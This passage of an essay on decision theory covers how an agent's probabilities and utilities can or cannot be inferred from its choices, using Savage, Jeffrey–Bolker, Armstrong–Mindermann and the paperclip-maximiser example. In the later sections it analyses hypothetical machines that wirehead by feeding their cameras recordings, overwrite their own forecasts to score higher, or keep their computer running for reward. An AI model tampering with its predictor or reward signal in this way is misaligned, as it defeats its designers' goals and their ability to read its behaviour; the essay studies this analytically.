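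Savage's own reply was to describe outcomes more fully, for example as "50 dollars and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that this creates impossible options, such as receiving "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" when it has failed. It also rules out by definition state-dependent utility, which insurance economists find useful. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends full descriptions, arguing that an outcome should include everything that matters to the agent. He seems right about that, but fuller descriptions don't make the robot's probabilities easier to infer from its choices, because nobody can offer it a fall from a safe bridge.

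Observers can sometimes infer beliefs if the agent can influence the state. Suppose the even-odds robot can add steel plates at no cost, raising the probability that the bridge is safe from 0.5 to 0.9. A rival explanation has to divide the probability of safety by some factor *k* and the probability of danger by some factor *m*, and multiply the utilities to compensate. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 both without the plates and with them:

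0.5/k + 0.5/m = 1

0.9/k + 0.1/m = 1

The only solution is k = m = 1, so there is no rival explanation of this kind. Baccelli builds on Jacques Drèze's 1961 work to prove a general version of this result, and notes that it assumes utility doesn't also depend on which act the agent chooses. He also shows that an agent without influence may still reveal its beliefs if it judges each act by the least favourable of several probability functions, though an ordinary expected-utility maximiser without influence can't reveal its beliefs.

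Karni and David Schmeidler suggested asking about imaginary lotteries instead. Mr Smith might compare a 0.3 chance of "50 dollars and the operation has failed" with a 0.6 chance of the same outcome. The lottery fixes the probabilities, so his own opinion is irrelevant. His answers reveal his utilities, which one can then divide out of his actual bets. *State-Dependent Utilities* proves a similar theorem. Baccelli points out that no real choice matches such comparisons, because people never choose between one set of beliefs and another.

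A robot that can edit its forecast can choose between beliefs. If it is hedonistic, meaning that it scores each edit by the forecast it will hold afterwards, its choices could supply the missing information about its utilities. A realistic robot's choices don't resolve the ambiguity, because it scores every edit by its present forecast.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave an axiomatic foundation in the 1960s, has this ambiguity built in. John Broome calls the Bolker–Jeffrey version of expected utility radically different from Savage's. Probability and utility both attach to propositions, such as "the bridge is safe" or "the robot crosses". The utility of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true. For A and B that can't both be true,

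V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Now replace P and V as follows:

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a · V(A) + b) / (c · V(A) + d)

If ad is greater than bc, c · V(A) + d is always positive, and the new probabilities add up to 1, then the averaging rule still holds, because the denominator of V′ cancels the extra factor in P′. V′ also rises whenever V does, so the agent ranks every proposition as before.

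The two robots are an example of this. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 3/35 and d = 26/35, the extra factor is 1.6 for the safe bridge and 0.4 for the unsafe one. Multiplying the probabilities by this factor changes them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and dividing the utilities by it changes them from 10 and -4 to 6.25 and -10.

Because *c* is positive here, probability moves towards the propositions the robot likes. A predictor that overestimates the probability of these propositions in this particular way can therefore look the same as a sound predictor in an agent with different utilities. The ambiguity disappears only if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then *c* has to be zero, since any other value would make c · V(A) + d negative for some proposition. When *c* is zero, the probabilities can't change.

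Jeffrey's theory is a natural choice for embedded agents because it handles acts that affect the state of the world better than Savage's does. But when an agent's utilities are bounded, Jeffrey's theory separates the agent's beliefs from its values less definitely.

### Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

So far the agent has always chosen correctly by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. A corrupted predictor would be part of the planner.

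They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose a robot always takes the detour.

| What the robot values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Taking the detour | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not taking the detour | It picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | It takes the detour whatever the reward |

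All three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and more observation can't distinguish them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Simplicity doesn't help much either, because a short program can construct each explanation from a description of the behaviour, which makes all three nearly as simple as any explanation can be. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same complexity, in which the agent has the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it has.

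Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias precisely. For instance, it would have to include why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it matters because mistaking someone's goal for its opposite would be about as bad as an error could be.

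People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions, and say that nobody can learn them from observed behaviour alone.

### When the machinery settles the question

All these results concern an observer who sees only choices, but an engineer can also open the robot and examine its parts. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the orthodox view, which he attributes to Savage and Jeffrey, as treating preference as fundamental. He develops an alternative that doesn't start from preference, and for a machine it is natural to start from the parts instead.

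The two robots make the same choices before a repair but can choose differently after it. Suppose staying put is worth 0, and an engineer gives both robots a new predictor that puts the chance of a safe bridge at 0.5. The even-odds robot still scores crossing at 3 and crosses. The optimistic robot scores it at 0.5 × 6.25 + 0.5 × (-10), or about -1.9, and stays. So whether a robot has false beliefs or unusual values matters in practice, even if nobody could have told which from its earlier choices.

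The number 0.8 in a memory location marked "probability" may not be a forecast. It could be a weight that combines how likely the bridge is to be safe with how much that matters. The engineer has to check what the rest of the machine does with it. If half the bridges turn out to be safe and an updating routine moves the number towards 0.5, it is working as a forecast. If the choice routine then multiplies it by numbers that the updating routine never changes, those numbers are working as utilities. If somebody has overwritten a number with a 1, it will never move, so the engineer would have to check how the same routine treats other forecasts, or find a record of the edit.

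A network trained by reward may not have a separate predictor and utility function. An engineer can still describe it as having both, but the choice between equivalent descriptions is then largely a convention.

### Inputs, worlds and tendencies

Even if an engineer finds the utility function, people may disagree about what it is a function of. Readers of Heinisch's essay on defining wireheading argued about this in 2012. Tim Tyler said that every utility function is ultimately a function of sensory inputs and internal state, because no agent has any other information. An agent may extrapolate an external world, but it has to calculate that world from the same information.

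Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a powerful AI that achieves a goal in the external world unless its utility function is explicitly about a model of that world. His example was an AI that wants to maximise the number of gliders in a universe that runs on the Game of Life. Another reader asked what "want" could mean except having a model of the world and counting the gliders in it. Vladimir Nesov suggested that it means a tendency to produce many gliders. If an AI is an opaque jumble of wires, we may be able to describe what it tends to bring about even if we can't find a world model inside it.

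Tyler is right that a machine can only calculate with its inputs, but this doesn't determine what its utility function is about. Hibbard's model-based utility functions are functions of inputs in Tyler's sense and functions of a modelled world in Yudkowsky's. Only Yudkowsky's description makes it clear that the scores these functions assign can change when the agent's predictor changes.

Nesov's reading has the advantage of applying to any machine, even one with no separate parts. But what a machine tends to produce depends on its forecasts as well as its goals. An AI that wants gliders may produce very few if it has a bad model of the Game of Life. A tendency across many environments is better evidence of a goal than success in one, but a consistent error in the predictor would also persist across environments.

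### "This agent maximises paperclips"

The usual example of an AI with a simple goal is one that maximises paperclips. That description is less precise than it sounds, because two people could accept it and expect quite different behaviour from the AI.

Saying that a machine maximizes paperclips doesn't specify what its utility function takes as its argument. If the function scores the machine's camera images, the machine will play itself a recording of paperclips if it can. If it can't, it may make a few clips and keep its camera on them, since clips out of view don't add to its score. Even a function of real clips is ambiguous. Suppose the machine has enough wire for 100 clips and can make 100 a day for ten days. If the function counts the clips that exist at the end, the machine makes 100 and guards them. If it counts all the clips ever made, the machine melts them down each night and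 starts again, reaching a total of 1,000.

The claim also doesn't specify whose forecast is used to judge a plan, or when that forecast is made. Suppose the machine can buy good wire or cheap wire. The machine and its designers both expect the good wire to make 600 clips. The machine expects 1,000 from the cheap wire, but its designers know that this wire is brittle and expect 200. A machine that maximises clips by its own forecast will buy the cheap wire, and an observer who assumed that it shared the designers' forecast would conclude that it was maximising something other than paperclips. If the machine can also overwrite its forecast for the good wire with 5,000, it will do so if it is hedonistic and judges plans by its later forecast, but not if it is realistic and judges them by its current one.

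Whether a machine preserves its computer can depend on whether its utility function counts the predictor's own state. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes a computer that will salvage itself for spare parts if matter is scarce. A machine that values only clips would do the same. If it had no other wire and no clips to guard, it would melt its own computer to make a last 50 clips. But if its utility function also assigned 0.1 to each correct forecast, and it expected to make another 1,000 of them, it would keep the computer and use it to predict, correctly, that nothing would happen around it, because those forecasts would be worth 100 in total.

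Finally, a utility function doesn't specify how the machine searches for plans. Suppose it has plenty of wire, ten days and one device that makes 100 clips a day. If it compares only ways of using that device, it makes 1,000 clips. If it also considers spending five days building nine more devices, it makes 5,000 clips in the remaining five days. The search also affects whether it tampers with its predictor. A machine that never considers writing to its own memory won't do so, even if doing so would score higher under its utility function.

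A further problem arises when two such machines have to share some wire. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The proposer does best to offer the least the responder will accept, whether that is 40 percent or 10. Both outcomes are stable, and a utility function that counts only paperclips doesn't determine which one occurs. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues from such games that people's values, such as fairness, are part of how they decide and not just a ranking of outcomes. A commenter replied that one can add fairness to the utility function. This works for people who care about fairness, but a machine that counts only clips would still need another way to choose the lowest offer it will accept.

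### Utility without complete worlds

All these versions of the machine assume that it can recognise a paperclip. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) criticises a common view that makes this difficult, which Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, a utility function takes a complete physical description of a possible world and returns a number, which a program can calculate to any desired precision. The function would have to identify paperclips among particles or quantum fields, and a new theory of physics would require a new function.

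The requirement that a program can calculate the number also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose a complete history of the world is worth 10 if a button is pressed on any day and -10 if it never is. A program that reads the history can return 10 once it finds the press, but if there is no press it will search forever and never return -10.

Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, utilities attach to propositions such as "there are more paperclips", without requiring complete worlds. The agent only has to keep its expectations consistent as it learns. For example, an agent might assign probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it ever will press the button has fallen to 1/9,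 and its expected utility is about -7.8. The agent can calculate this without inspecting an endless history. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

One reviewer of the essay accepts that the choice of physical description is a real problem, but argues that Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution, because they don't say what language the propositions are in or how the agent should revise its utilities after an observation. The reviewer also gives a case in which the expectations can't be calculated. If the press happens on the day a randomly chosen program halts, the probability of a press is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. The reviewer doubts that anyone needs such preferences and would rather understand the computable ones first.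 Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that one can reject complete worlds without rejecting computable utility.

A modest defence of utility functions is also available: they belong to a model and needn't correspond to anything an engineer could find. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats decision theory as a model of agents whose choices make sense given their beliefs and goals, whatever those goals are. For many predictions, the model doesn't even have to separate beliefs from goals. Baccelli notes that the products of probability and utility are enough to predict much of the behaviour that interests economists. For the two robots these products are 5 and -2, which are enough to predict whether they will cross.

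The defence is weaker for someone who intends to repair the predictor, or who expects the agent to alter it, because how the products of probability and utility then change depends on what each factor was. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* claims that its computer's values stay stable as long as the computer's model describes the real world well. If the model is wrong, the computer may bring about something quite different from what it values, and knowing its utility function won't be enough to predict the outcome.
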